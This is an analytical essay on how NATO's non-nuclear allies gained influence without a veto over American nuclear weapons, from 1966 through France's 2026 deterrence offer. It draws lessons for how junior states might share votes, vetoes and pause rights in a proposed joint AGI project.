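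President Carter did not want to order production unless European governments publicly agreed to take the weapon. Schmidt thought a country without nuclear weapons should not have to make this decision for a country that had them. He still kept his party from rejecting the warhead outright, and his government was prepared to accept it if arms control talks failed and at least one other ally on the continent also took it. In April 1978, when the allies were close to a joint position, Carter deferred production.

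European reluctance probably affected this decision, since Carter might have gone ahead if several governments had openly asked for the weapon. But months of consultation had given Schmidt no control over the final choice, even though he had taken the greatest political risk to make deployment possible.

### The missile decision of 1979

Schmidt had already raised a wider concern in a speech in October 1977. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets throughout Western Europe, and the superpowers' talks on strategic arms did not limit it. That month the planning group turned an existing task force into the High Level Group, led by David McGiffert of the U.S. Defense Department. By the spring of 1978 the group favoured a modest increase in NATO's long-range weapons in Europe.

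Carter's government had not yet agreed. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified American records, lists three sources of pressure on the government: Schmidt's speech, the neutron warhead affair, and a campaign by former officials in the United States. In an August 1978 review, American officials judged that leaving NATO's forces as they were would be a "completely inadequate" response to West German concerns.

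In October one of the Americans told West German officials that the strategic situation had not fundamentally changed, although perceptions of it had. Walter Stützle of the West German defence ministry answered that reality had changed too. The Americans went on to support the missiles. Because at least some of the Americans saw the problem mainly as one of European confidence, their support is strong evidence of allied influence.

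Bonn also wanted NATO to combine the missiles with an offer of arms control talks, and it would not accept new land-based missiles unless other allies did. Both conditions shaped the plan that the ministers approved on 12 December 1979. The United States would deploy 572 missiles and offer to negotiate limits with Moscow. All 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles would go to West Germany, but the 464 cruise missiles would be spread among several countries, including Italy, which volunteered near the end.

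The British had more mixed views. Lutsch writes that Britain and West Germany pushed a reluctant United States towards the missiles, but Burr's records show that British officials thought the West Germans had overreacted to the SS-20. They supported new missiles anyway, to avoid a loss of confidence in the alliance. They also opposed any West German part in operating weapons that could reach the Soviet Union.

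The smaller allies had less effect on the plan. Denmark proposed a six-month delay, but no other government supported it. The Dutch wanted to approve production but decide on deployment later. David Aaron, the White House representative, replied that Congress would not pay for missiles without a decision to deploy them. But nobody could force the Dutch to accept missiles on their soil, and they announced they would wait two years before deciding. Belgium put off its acceptance for six months.

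The Dutch also persuaded the others to mention that arms control might succeed so well that NATO would not need the missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate this whole class of missiles. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, quote President Reagan taking credit for inventing the "zero option" six years earlier, but the Dutch had raised a version of it in 1979.

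Washington also proposed withdrawing 1,000 older nuclear warheads from Europe. The Pentagon had wanted to remove such weapons for years. The new missiles made a reduction easier for the allies to accept, and the reduction helped them justify the missiles at home.

### Territory, time and authority

| Decision | Time the allies had | What they could withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on first use, 1969 | About a year | Agreement to a common text | Close to the European view |
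| Advance authority over demolition mines | Several years | Little that Washington needed | Refused |
| Use of weapons by West German forces, 1968 | Less than a year | West German crews and aircraft | The chancellor could stop it |
| Agreement with Moscow, June 1973 | None for most allies | Nothing | Reassurance afterwards |
| Worldwide alert, October 1973 | None | Nothing in time | Most learned of it afterwards |
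| Neutron warhead, 1977–78 | About ten months | Sites for the weapon | Carter deferred it despite Schmidt's efforts |
| 572 missiles, 1977–79 | Just over two years | Sites for the missiles | West Germany's main conditions met |

The allies did best when Washington needed their land, crews or signature and they had months to bargain. The demolition mines do not fit this pattern well, because the allies had both territory and time. Washington was willing to change a document or deploy different missiles, but it refused to give up any of the President's authority over nuclear release, as the allies were asking.

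British ministers ran into a similar limit over the American cruise missiles in 1983. They considered insisting that the prime minister agree before the missiles left their bases. The Americans objected that moving the missiles protected them and was not a decision to use them, and that commanders already had authority to move them. The British dropped the demand, and the two governments referred the matter to NATO's existing procedures.

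### How historians judge the group

In *A nuclear education*, the historian Timothy Sayle emphasises McNamara's wish to inform the allies. On this view, the group's main purpose was to teach allied ministers enough that they would accept American reasoning.

Some of what happened later supports this view. The ministers repeatedly agreed that NATO had enough nuclear weapons, and the West Germans became less keen on demolition mines after studying them. In 1968 the group concluded that using nuclear weapons first "is not necessarily in NATO's interest", as the Americans had been stressing. But the allies refused to give up the option of first use, and in the late 1970s they pressed for missiles that the United States had not planned to send. Sayle's article ends with the founding of the group, so it is better evidence of McNamara's intentions than of the results.

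Of two older books, Helga Haftendorn's *NATO and the Nuclear Revolution* (1996) covers the crisis of 1966–67, when the group was new, and Paul Buteux's *The Politics of Nuclear Consultation in NATO* (1983) covers 1965 to 1980, including the missile decision. The difference matters because the early meetings were mostly American briefings, and the strongest evidence of allied influence comes later.

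People who took part tended to rate the group highly. In May 1969 Healey told MPs that it had done more about the problems of nuclear control in the alliance than anything before it, according to Hansard (1969). But he had helped to create the group, and his government was then drafting the guidelines with Bonn. Lutsch, who had access to declassified records, also thinks the allies made real gains. He writes that both sides learned from the work on the guidelines, as governments exposed their disagreements and still reached a compromise.

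It is harder to say how much of this influence came from the group itself. Bonn won its right over West German forces in letters between two leaders, and it set out its conditions for the missiles in private talks with the Americans. West Germany hosted about half of NATO's theatre nuclear weapons and had the largest army in Western Europe, so Washington would have had to consider its views anyway. The group probably mattered more to countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands, which had fewer other ways to influence Washington, but in 1979 they failed to change the main decision.

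## Were the non-nuclear allies content with a voice and no veto?

When the planning group first met in Washington in February 1966, the ministers without nuclear weapons asked for three assurances, which Hughes set down that September:

1. An attack on them would bring a timely nuclear reaction.
2. Nobody would start nuclear strikes prematurely, especially from the territory of the member concerned.
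3. All members would share the risks of nuclear devastation as equally as possible.

The non-nuclear allies did not ask for ownership or a vote on firing, so their list of requests is a fair standard for judging the Nuclear Planning Group, which offered neither. A veto would have protected them only against premature use. It could not have made the Americans fire or moved the battlefield away from Central Europe.

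NATO never fully met any of these requests. The 1969 guidelines made a timely reaction somewhat more likely, but a US president could still refuse. The allies got more protection against premature use, because host countries' views carried special weight and the 1968 arrangement covered West German forces, though American units on German soil could still fire. NATO did least to equalise the risks, since tactical weapons would have done most of their damage in Europe. The missiles it agreed to deploy in 1979 partly addressed this because they could reach the Soviet Union, but the superpowers agreed in 1987 to scrap them. Bonn had also insisted that other allies host some of these missiles, partly to share the danger.

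### The forecast of September 1966

Hughes wrote his paper to answer much the same question about the Special Committee. He judged that a permanent successor "may well suffice" to satisfy West Germany's remaining wishes, if it kept up the momentum of the previous sixteen months.

Most of Hughes's reasons had little to do with the committee. Europeans feared war less than they had in the early 1960s, and many Germans wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, which a new campaign for a hardware solution would have damaged. The other allies had shown no enthusiasm for the fleet. France would have vehemently opposed a new attempt, and this seemed to matter to Bonn. Erhard, Schröder and von Hassel were still publicly committed to a hardware solution, but Hughes expected them to repeat this mainly for the record. He thought failing to get one would hurt them no more than losing the fleet had.

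He also said that a permanent committee could make its members more confident that NATO would defend Europe with nuclear weapons. They could expect a say in where and when NATO used them, provided the allies worked out procedures for timely consultation. A part in targeting and a permanent seat in NATO's only inner circle would, he said, give West Germany status. But Hughes did not explain how a committee could spread the risks more equally.

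He also recorded the German objections. Officials in Bonn had repeatedly said that consultation was not enough and that the alliance needed joint ownership and control. After the committee's first meeting, in November 1965, they told the Americans privately that the committee might draw attention away from the fleet and that Britain held too many places in its working groups. In February 1966 von Hassel said again that consultation alone would not satisfy German interests, though he did not press for a joint force then.

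Hughes probably underestimated how much Bonn still wanted. He believed that West Germany already had a part in deciding when and where NATO would use tactical weapons, because those on its soil were under dual-key control. But Lutsch found that the dual-key arrangement gave Bonn much less control than this before 1968.

### What Bonn did next

German calls for hardware faded, and Erhard told Johnson that same month that nobody expected it any longer. But Bonn wanted more than a seat in the planning group. According to the State Department, West Germany was still especially concerned after the group was founded about prior consultation and its part in decisions on nuclear use. In March 1968 Johnson approved arrangements to satisfy West Germany's requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field", and he exchanged letters with Kiesinger that September.

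West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. No NATO member has built nuclear weapons since France.

Hughes had made one exception to his forecast, for a sharp rise in tension between East and West. In August 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. According to the State Department, the allies responded that November with promises to improve their forces and a warning to Moscow. Its account mentions no new German demand for a joint force, which gives Hughes's forecast some support. But by then the United States had signed a treaty that ruled out such a force, so Bonn had little to gain from asking.

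### Other reasons to accept

Hughes predicted West Germany's behaviour well, but that does not prove that consultation caused it, because several other things were pushing Bonn the same way.

The wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ruled out joint ownership before NATO founded the planning group, so by the time Bonn had a permanent seat, it could no longer realistically hope for a share in the weapons. Its silence about hardware after 1966 might mean that the group had satisfied it, or only that it knew it would be refused. Hughes thought that Bonn would sign a treaty if it first got the minimum it wanted in security and status, which might still include "some semblance" of hardware. Bonn signed without any hardware, but only after it had the letters of 1968.

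Détente with the Soviet Union and the suspension of talks on the fleet probably explain more of the decline in German pressure than McNamara's committee does. Hughes traced the decline to the spring of 1965. McNamara proposed the committee on 31 May, and it did not meet until November, so it can hardly have started the decline. It could have kept the decline going after Erhard's last request for hardware in December 1965.

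West Germany depended on allied soldiers, and in the summer of 1966 it had reason to worry about keeping them. Britain was short of money and wanted to withdraw some of its forces unless Bonn covered their cost. The United States had a milder version of the same problem. Three-way talks began late that year, during the final negotiations over the planning group, and Bonn may not have wanted to quarrel with its allies over both troops and nuclear weapons. But John McCloy, the American negotiator, met heavy German resistance to paying the full cost, and Bonn was still refusing when the talks paused at the end of the year. If fear of losing the troops had made Bonn drop its nuclear demands, it might have been readier to pay for them. An agreement in April 1967 avoided large troop cuts.

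Bonn may have been content because the group gave it a seat among the leading powers, rather than because of the consultation itself. The complaint about British places in the working groups suggests that rank mattered to Bonn. If rank was the main reason, the group could have kept Bonn happy even if its discussions had changed nothing. NATO ended this privilege in 1979 by opening the group to every member, and West Germany remained active in it. By then, however, Bonn also had its own arrangement with Washington and was bargaining successfully over the new missiles.

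### How to tell contentment from lack of choice

Some of the usual evidence that the non-nuclear allies were content is also consistent with their having had no choice. A content ally would stop asking for more even when asking was safe, and would have little interest in another protector, whereas an ally without a choice would go along with the arrangement until something changed and then ask again.

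| What to look at | If Bonn was content | If Bonn had no choice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for joint ownership after 1966 | None | None, because the treaty ruled it out | Almost none |
| A national bomb | None | None, because other powers would have reacted strongly | None |
| Requests for more say over use, which the treaty allowed | Few | Repeated | Bonn asked for a right of consent in 1967 and for special influence for host countries |
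| Joining the treaty | Quickly | Slowly | Signed more than a year after it opened, ratified in 1975 |
| A French alternative | Refused | Accepted once it became cheap | Refused in 1964, accepted in 2026 |

West Germany did not acquire a bomb, which was the outcome the Americans cared about most, but this is the weakest evidence that it was content. Its requests for more say over nuclear use are more informative, because it could make them without breaking the treaty or threatening anyone, and it kept making them. It also got a veto over the selective use of nuclear weapons by its own forces, so the ally whose satisfaction mattered most to Washington had more than a voice.

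West Germany seems to have largely accepted not owning nuclear weapons, but was much less content with only being consulted about them. Its delay over the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to interpret, because it had other reasons to hesitate, including reunification. Records of what ministers told their own cabinets would be better evidence than what they said at NATO, since politicians who have lost an argument often prefer to look satisfied.

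### Italy, Turkey, the Netherlands and Canada

Hughes found that the other non-nuclear allies still had some doubts about the United States but were not pressing for a change. They differed in what they wanted:

- **Italy** mainly wanted to belong, and a permanent seat gave it that. It is the best example of an ally content with its place.
- **Turkey** wanted a faster nuclear reaction. A stronger right to be consulted, let alone a veto, could have worked against this.
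- **The Netherlands** cared more about a seat than about the final decision, and it could hold back its territory when it disliked the result.
- **Canada** came closest to asking for a collective veto. When the Americans refused to let the Council block weapons that a president had released, Canada stayed in the group anyway.

Canada wanted a stronger right, failed to get it and still took part, so an ally's participation does not prove that it was content.

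### Macron's offer of March 2026

For most of the period since 1966, these governments had no other nuclear protector to turn to. France has now offered to be a partial one. On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy he called forward deterrence. France would let its nuclear-armed aircraft deploy temporarily to allied countries for the first time but would not share decision-making, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Allies could also join French nuclear exercises, according to *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) stresses that the weapons, the chain of command and the decision to use them would all stay French, unlike in NATO's nuclear sharing.

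Erhard had turned down a similar offer from de Gaulle in 1964. This time, in March, Macron named eight countries, and all responded positively: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Finland joined in September. By December Norway was also taking part, and France was in talks with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to Acento's *Dinamarca se une al plan de disuasión nuclear de Francia*. Italy and Turkey were not among these countries, but Macron had not named them in March, so their absence may reflect his invitation more than how content they are with Washington.

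Germany moved first. Höller (2026) reports in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* that Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz set up a steering group in the same week as the speech, to hold a "doctrinal dialogue" and discuss the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. They agreed that German conventional forces would join French nuclear exercises. They said the arrangement "will add to, not substitute for" NATO's nuclear deterrence and sharing, and that both countries would keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By late July a German air base near Cologne had briefly hosted a nuclear-capable French Rafale (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

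Belgium followed with its own steering group. The French president's office announced the group's first meeting on 1 October in *La France et la Belgique ont tenu leur première réunion* (2026). Two weeks later the Dutch defence ministry reported a first Franco-Dutch meeting, according to Report's *Нидерланды и Франция провели переговоры по вопросам ядерного сдерживания* (2026). On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, agreed on a framework for cooperation. They promised a structured dialogue and practical cooperation between their armed forces, while respecting the independence of the French deterrent, according to Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026). In the 1960s the Dutch foreign minister had been determined to obstruct any purely continental nuclear force.

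Denmark reached a similar agreement the next day. The full text, published by the Danish prime minister's office (Statsministeriet) as *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, contains no promise to consult Copenhagen before France uses a nuclear weapon. The cooperation also has to fit existing Danish policy, under which no nuclear deployment on Danish soil is planned. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said Denmark would gain joint training and better access to intelligence, according to The Brussels Times' *Denmark and France announce nuclear deterrence pact* (2026).

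On paper, this gives Macron's partners less of a voice than the Nuclear Planning Group gives its members. They deal with France one at a time, not together, so it is harder for them to combine against a French position the way the Europeans did against American views when they drafted the 1969 guidelines.

### A second voice, or insurance?

The French offer makes more sense as insurance than as a way for the allies to gain more say. Suppose, for illustration, Moscow believes that the United States would answer an attack on a certain ally with nuclear weapons with probability 0.9, and that France would do so, independently, with probability 0.2. The probability that at least one would respond is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92, so France adds only 2 percentage points. If Moscow's estimate for the United States falls to 0.5, the probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 0.60, and France adds 10 points.

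The same French terms become five times as valuable without giving the ally any more control. This may help explain why Bonn turned France down in 1964 and Berlin did not in 2026. The independence assumption favors the French offer, though, because a threat that frightened Washington might frighten Paris too. If France would act only when the United States did, its offer would add nothing.

The timing fits this explanation. Macron had already spoken of a "European dimension" to French deterrence in 2020, but CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* describes the idea as largely theoretical for France's allies until 2026. The paper places the new speech in the context of the war in Ukraine and shifting American priorities. In RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, published in September, Aylin Matlé argues that American plans to reduce conventional forces for Europe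 undermine trust in the nuclear guarantee, even though the two are formally separate. In October The Hague Insider (2026) reported that Jetten had called the United States a less predictable ally.

The comparison with 2020 is imperfect, because Macron also offered much more in 2026, including deployments and exercises. Russia is another possible cause. Frederiksen justified the Danish agreement by pointing to the war in Ukraine and Russian sabotage in Europe, and Matlé notes that Moscow has lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons. But a greater Russian threat alone would be a reason to ask Washington for more, as Schmidt did in 1977, so turning to France as well suggests some doubt about American protection.

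It is hard to tell how much doubt there is, because the insurance requires little of the partners. They contribute conventional forces to exercises and may host aircraft temporarily, without having to leave any NATO arrangement. Erhard would have had to defy Washington to accept it, but today's partners do not. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in March that a "greater European complexion" to NATO's nuclear deterrence would be reasonable.

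Matlé and Jetten describe doubts about whether the United States will stay committed to Europe, not about how much it consults its allies, so more meetings of the Nuclear Planning Group might not remove them. The doubts concern the first assurance of 1966, that an attack would bring a timely nuclear reaction, which neither a voice nor a veto could guarantee. France cannot guarantee it either, but it can make Moscow consider how a second government might respond.

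The partners are therefore again accepting a voice without a veto, this time from France and mostly as insurance against American withdrawal. They have not replaced the American arrangement. Matlé writes that Berlin still wants to rely on NATO's nuclear sharing, and the Dutch continue to provide aircraft that could carry American bombs. A government that had lost all faith in Washington might be expected to give up that role first. Britain, which has its own weapons and works closely with France, is instead rejoining NATO's nuclear sharing mission.

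## Would junior partners in a joint AGI project accept the same bargain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, more cheaply. In a joint AGI project, several states would build and govern the most capable AI systems together, with one of them supplying most of the resources. No such project exists, but researchers have published several proposals for one. In the most detailed proposal, the United States is the senior partner, and the junior partners include Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, which all argued with Washington about nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

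### Votes and vetoes in the proposals

That plan comes from *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project and would hire one or more companies to do the project's work.

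Votes would follow shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the project's rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to new members, including companies, which would have no vote.

A simple majority of votes would settle most questions. The United States would hold that majority by itself, so it could decide these questions alone, and the allies could not pass anything without it. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States would need five allies, and any four allies could block a decision. Major decisions include which company does the work, what limits to set on the model's aims, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained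 model and let anyone who has them run it).

Counting founders protects the allies better than counting votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares that carry a vote. The United States would then have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach two-thirds alone. The draft treaty attached to the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the founders' agreement. An ally that signed that text might have no share in a veto.

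Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing sites would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have switches to shut the sites down. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Like Bowie's mixed crews, these measures are meant to stop one government from seizing shared property.

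The model for this plan is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The United States and its allies signed the founding agreements in August 1964, while the Paris group was still arguing over who could fire the fleet's missiles. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5. But fourteen kinds of decision required another 12.5 per cent, which Washington could not get without some European support. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could only delay a contract. In practice the members made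 most decisions unanimously.

Other proposals give foreign governments a smaller part or leave out the senior partner:

- **Shareholding.** Under *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, companies would develop AGI within a framework set by a government, and people and institutions abroad could buy shares in them. Foreign influence would come mainly from owning shares.
- **An American project.** Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a project under the direct control of the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse the training of new models or an expansion of what they may do. The board would check the project's leaders, but not on behalf of allies.
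- **A project without a superpower.** Uppsala University (2026) suggests that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data, and share the costs and key decisions. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) has a similar plan and names CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

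*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has the opposite aim, because it would halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but its voting rules are still useful here. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The Council could invite other governments to join its debates and could give them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. Those governments would have roughly what an ally has in the Nuclear Planning Group, except that the planning group adopts common policy by consensus.

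None of these proposals appears to use the Multilateral Force or the Nuclear Planning Group as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It covers the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the international inspection agency and the failed American plan of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, but not NATO's arguments over sharing control. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) mentions NATO only to contrast an alliance that deters a threat with the coalition the treaty's supporters want, which would defeat one.

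### The two cases compared

| | NATO's nuclear weapons in the 1960s | A joint AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| What the senior partner holds | Nearly all the warheads and the order to fire them | The leading AI companies and, in Forethought's plan, 52 per cent of the votes and half the computing sites |
| What junior partners can withhold | Territory, troops, crews and aircraft | Chips and the machines that make them, sites, talent, money and access to their markets |
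| Whether they could build alone | Britain and France did, but other powers would have reacted strongly to a West German bomb | Unlikely for any one of them, and a joint attempt might bring American retaliation |
| How often anyone uses it | Never in war | Every day |
| How fast decisions fall | Hours, or minutes under attack | Usually weeks or months, but perhaps minutes if a system gets out of control |
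| Whether use can be undone | No | The project can withdraw a service but cannot recall weights once it has released them |
| What members gain | Protection and rank | Income, access to the models, and military and scientific uses |
| Whether outsiders object | The Soviet Union did, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty ruled out joint ownership | China might, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make Chinese membership likelier |

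Today's allies can withhold more than NATO's members could in the 1960s. The United States could then build every part of its nuclear arsenal at home and needed its allies mainly for places to put it. It cannot yet make everything it needs for AI at home. Forethought points out that ASML, a Dutch company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one, play roles in the chip industry that nobody else can currently fill. Junior partners today might therefore get better terms than NATO's members did, at least at the start.

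### Why they might accept

NATO's non-nuclear members accepted consultation without a veto because their other choices were worse, and the same is probably true of most junior partners in an AGI project. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the full range of technology AI needs. If the United States built AGI without these countries, they would have little say over it and might depend on Washington for access. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes reliance on American nuclear protection as "arguably the least bad among a set of poor options", and a Dutch or Korean minister could reach the same view of a junior share in AGI.

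Intelsat is good evidence for this because many of the same governments were bargaining with Washington in the same years. According to Forethought, the Europeans considered threatening to launch a rival satellite system, realised their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best deal they could get.

Their successors could make the same threat with better technology behind it, but carrying it out would hurt them. In the 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, an analyst, expects Washington to respond to an independent project with tariffs, less shared intelligence, a block on Nvidia's chips or limits on American coding tools. He thinks the partners could survive this only by withholding Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips until Washington agreed to share. He also thinks the attempt probably won't happen, partly because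 politicians are months behind events.

The threat might still be useful to governments that never meant to carry it out. Forethought lists an "Airbus for AGI" as one way allies could press the United States to let them in. It also recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before negotiating. In the 1960s the Europeans split over the fleet, and each government explained its own objections to Washington.

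Washington would also find these terms easier to grant than a vote on firing missiles. Forethought argues that a joint project could get most of its benefits by giving other countries influence over a few decisions while the United States ran everything else. The fleet's decisions could not be divided this way, because the one that mattered to everyone was whether to fire.

### Why they might refuse

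NATO's promises of consultation have never been tested in a nuclear war, which probably helped them last, because governments could go on believing that they would influence the decision. Partners in an AGI project would find out within months whether they had influence, because the project would constantly decide which countries got computing time and what the models would refuse to do. But frequent decisions also let partners trade support on one for support on another, which may be one reason Intelsat's members agreed so often.

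The gains from AI are also easier to divide than the gains from deterrence. The American nuclear threat that kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe protected Belgium without making Denmark less safe, but computing time or profits that go to one partner cannot go to another. A right to be consulted is a poor way of settling shares, so partners would want a formula in the treaty. Forethought expects the size of the gains to make agreement easier, because even a small fraction could be worth an enormous amount. That argument is persuasive if a government compares its share with getting nothing, but less so if it compares its share with its neighbour's, as Bonn compared its rank with Britain's.

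The strongest reason for junior partners to refuse is that an AGI project would not protect them the way the American nuclear guarantee protected NATO allies. Because the Soviets feared nuclear war, even a doubtful American promise was worth something to an ally. If a hostile government attacked Dutch power stations with AI, the Netherlands would need the project to supply working defences, and the attacker might not be deterred by America's better models.

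The junior partners might also have to worry that the senior partner would dominate them. NATO's members did not expect the United States to use its weapons that way, but a government that alone controlled AI far more capable than anyone else's might be able to dominate its partners without military force. Forethought designed the shutdown switches and divided weights with this danger in mind.

The allies' bargaining power in an AGI project might also not last. West Germany could still use its territory and army as leverage after it joined the planning group. A country that supplies chips can stop future deliveries but cannot take back the chips it has already delivered. Forethought accepts that the United States could stop depending on its allies once it owned enough chips to develop AGI or could make them at home.

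Timing also mattered in the satellite negotiations. The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 partly because the agreement promised a new negotiation later, when everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk. The lead did shrink, and the 1973 agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The draft AGI treaty similarly promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If AGI widened the American lead, the allies would negotiate those arrangements from a weaker position than before.

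Junior partners would therefore probably accept an unequal share, because staying out looks worse. But they would have more reason than NATO's members to insist on binding rights before joining, because they would soon lose the leverage they needed to improve on a consultative seat later.

### Three designs that the case suggests

Junior partners could have a veto over a few named decisions. West Germany's 1968 veto covered only the selective use of nuclear weapons by its own forces. Intelsat and Forethought's plan similarly have a short list of decisions on which the senior partner needs support. The partners in an AGI project could start their list with irreversible steps, above all the release of model weights.

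But such a list can leave out important decisions, just as the Athens Guidelines left out the alert of 1973. In the AGI plan, the gap may be the use of a model inside the project. The list covers deployment, but the project might use a powerful model to help design its successor long before it deployed anything. The partners could close this gap by adding the two decisions that Hastings-Woodhouse gives to her board, whether to train new models and whether to expand their permissions.

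Each addition would slow the project and give the allies more chances to hold it up. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms export controls by consensus. Critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. A time limit like Intelsat's 60 days would prevent permanent deadlock, but it would turn the veto into a right to delay.

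Italy could refuse the use of the Jupiter missiles on its soil. A country that hosts a project data centre could have the same right of consent over the work done there. This right would be easy to write down and fairly easy to enforce, because the host controls the site and its electricity supply.

Hosting sites would not give any one country much power, though. If the eight junior founders shared the sites outside the United States equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the project's computing power. The project could lose that and carry on, and it might move the work to another country much faster than anyone could have moved a missile base. The hosts would have to refuse together to make much difference. Spreading out the sites would also mean guarding more of them against theft, and a host could seize the machines on its territory. The Americans might respond by keeping the most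 important work at home.

NATO promised to consult its allies "if time permits", so in an emergency they might not be consulted at all. The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change some limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. In a joint AGI project, any founder or the project's director could pause a system at once, and the partners would then vote on whether to resume.

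NATO could not have used this rule, because holding fire for thirty days might have meant losing the war. Pausing an AI system will often do much less harm. But if a rival were only a few months behind, a nervous or hostile partner could do serious damage by calling one pause after another, so the project would need to limit repeated pauses. The rule also doesn't help in emergencies that require the partners to act, for example by using a new model to counter a large cyberattack. In those cases, the senior partner would probably demand the right to go ahead and tell the others afterwards.
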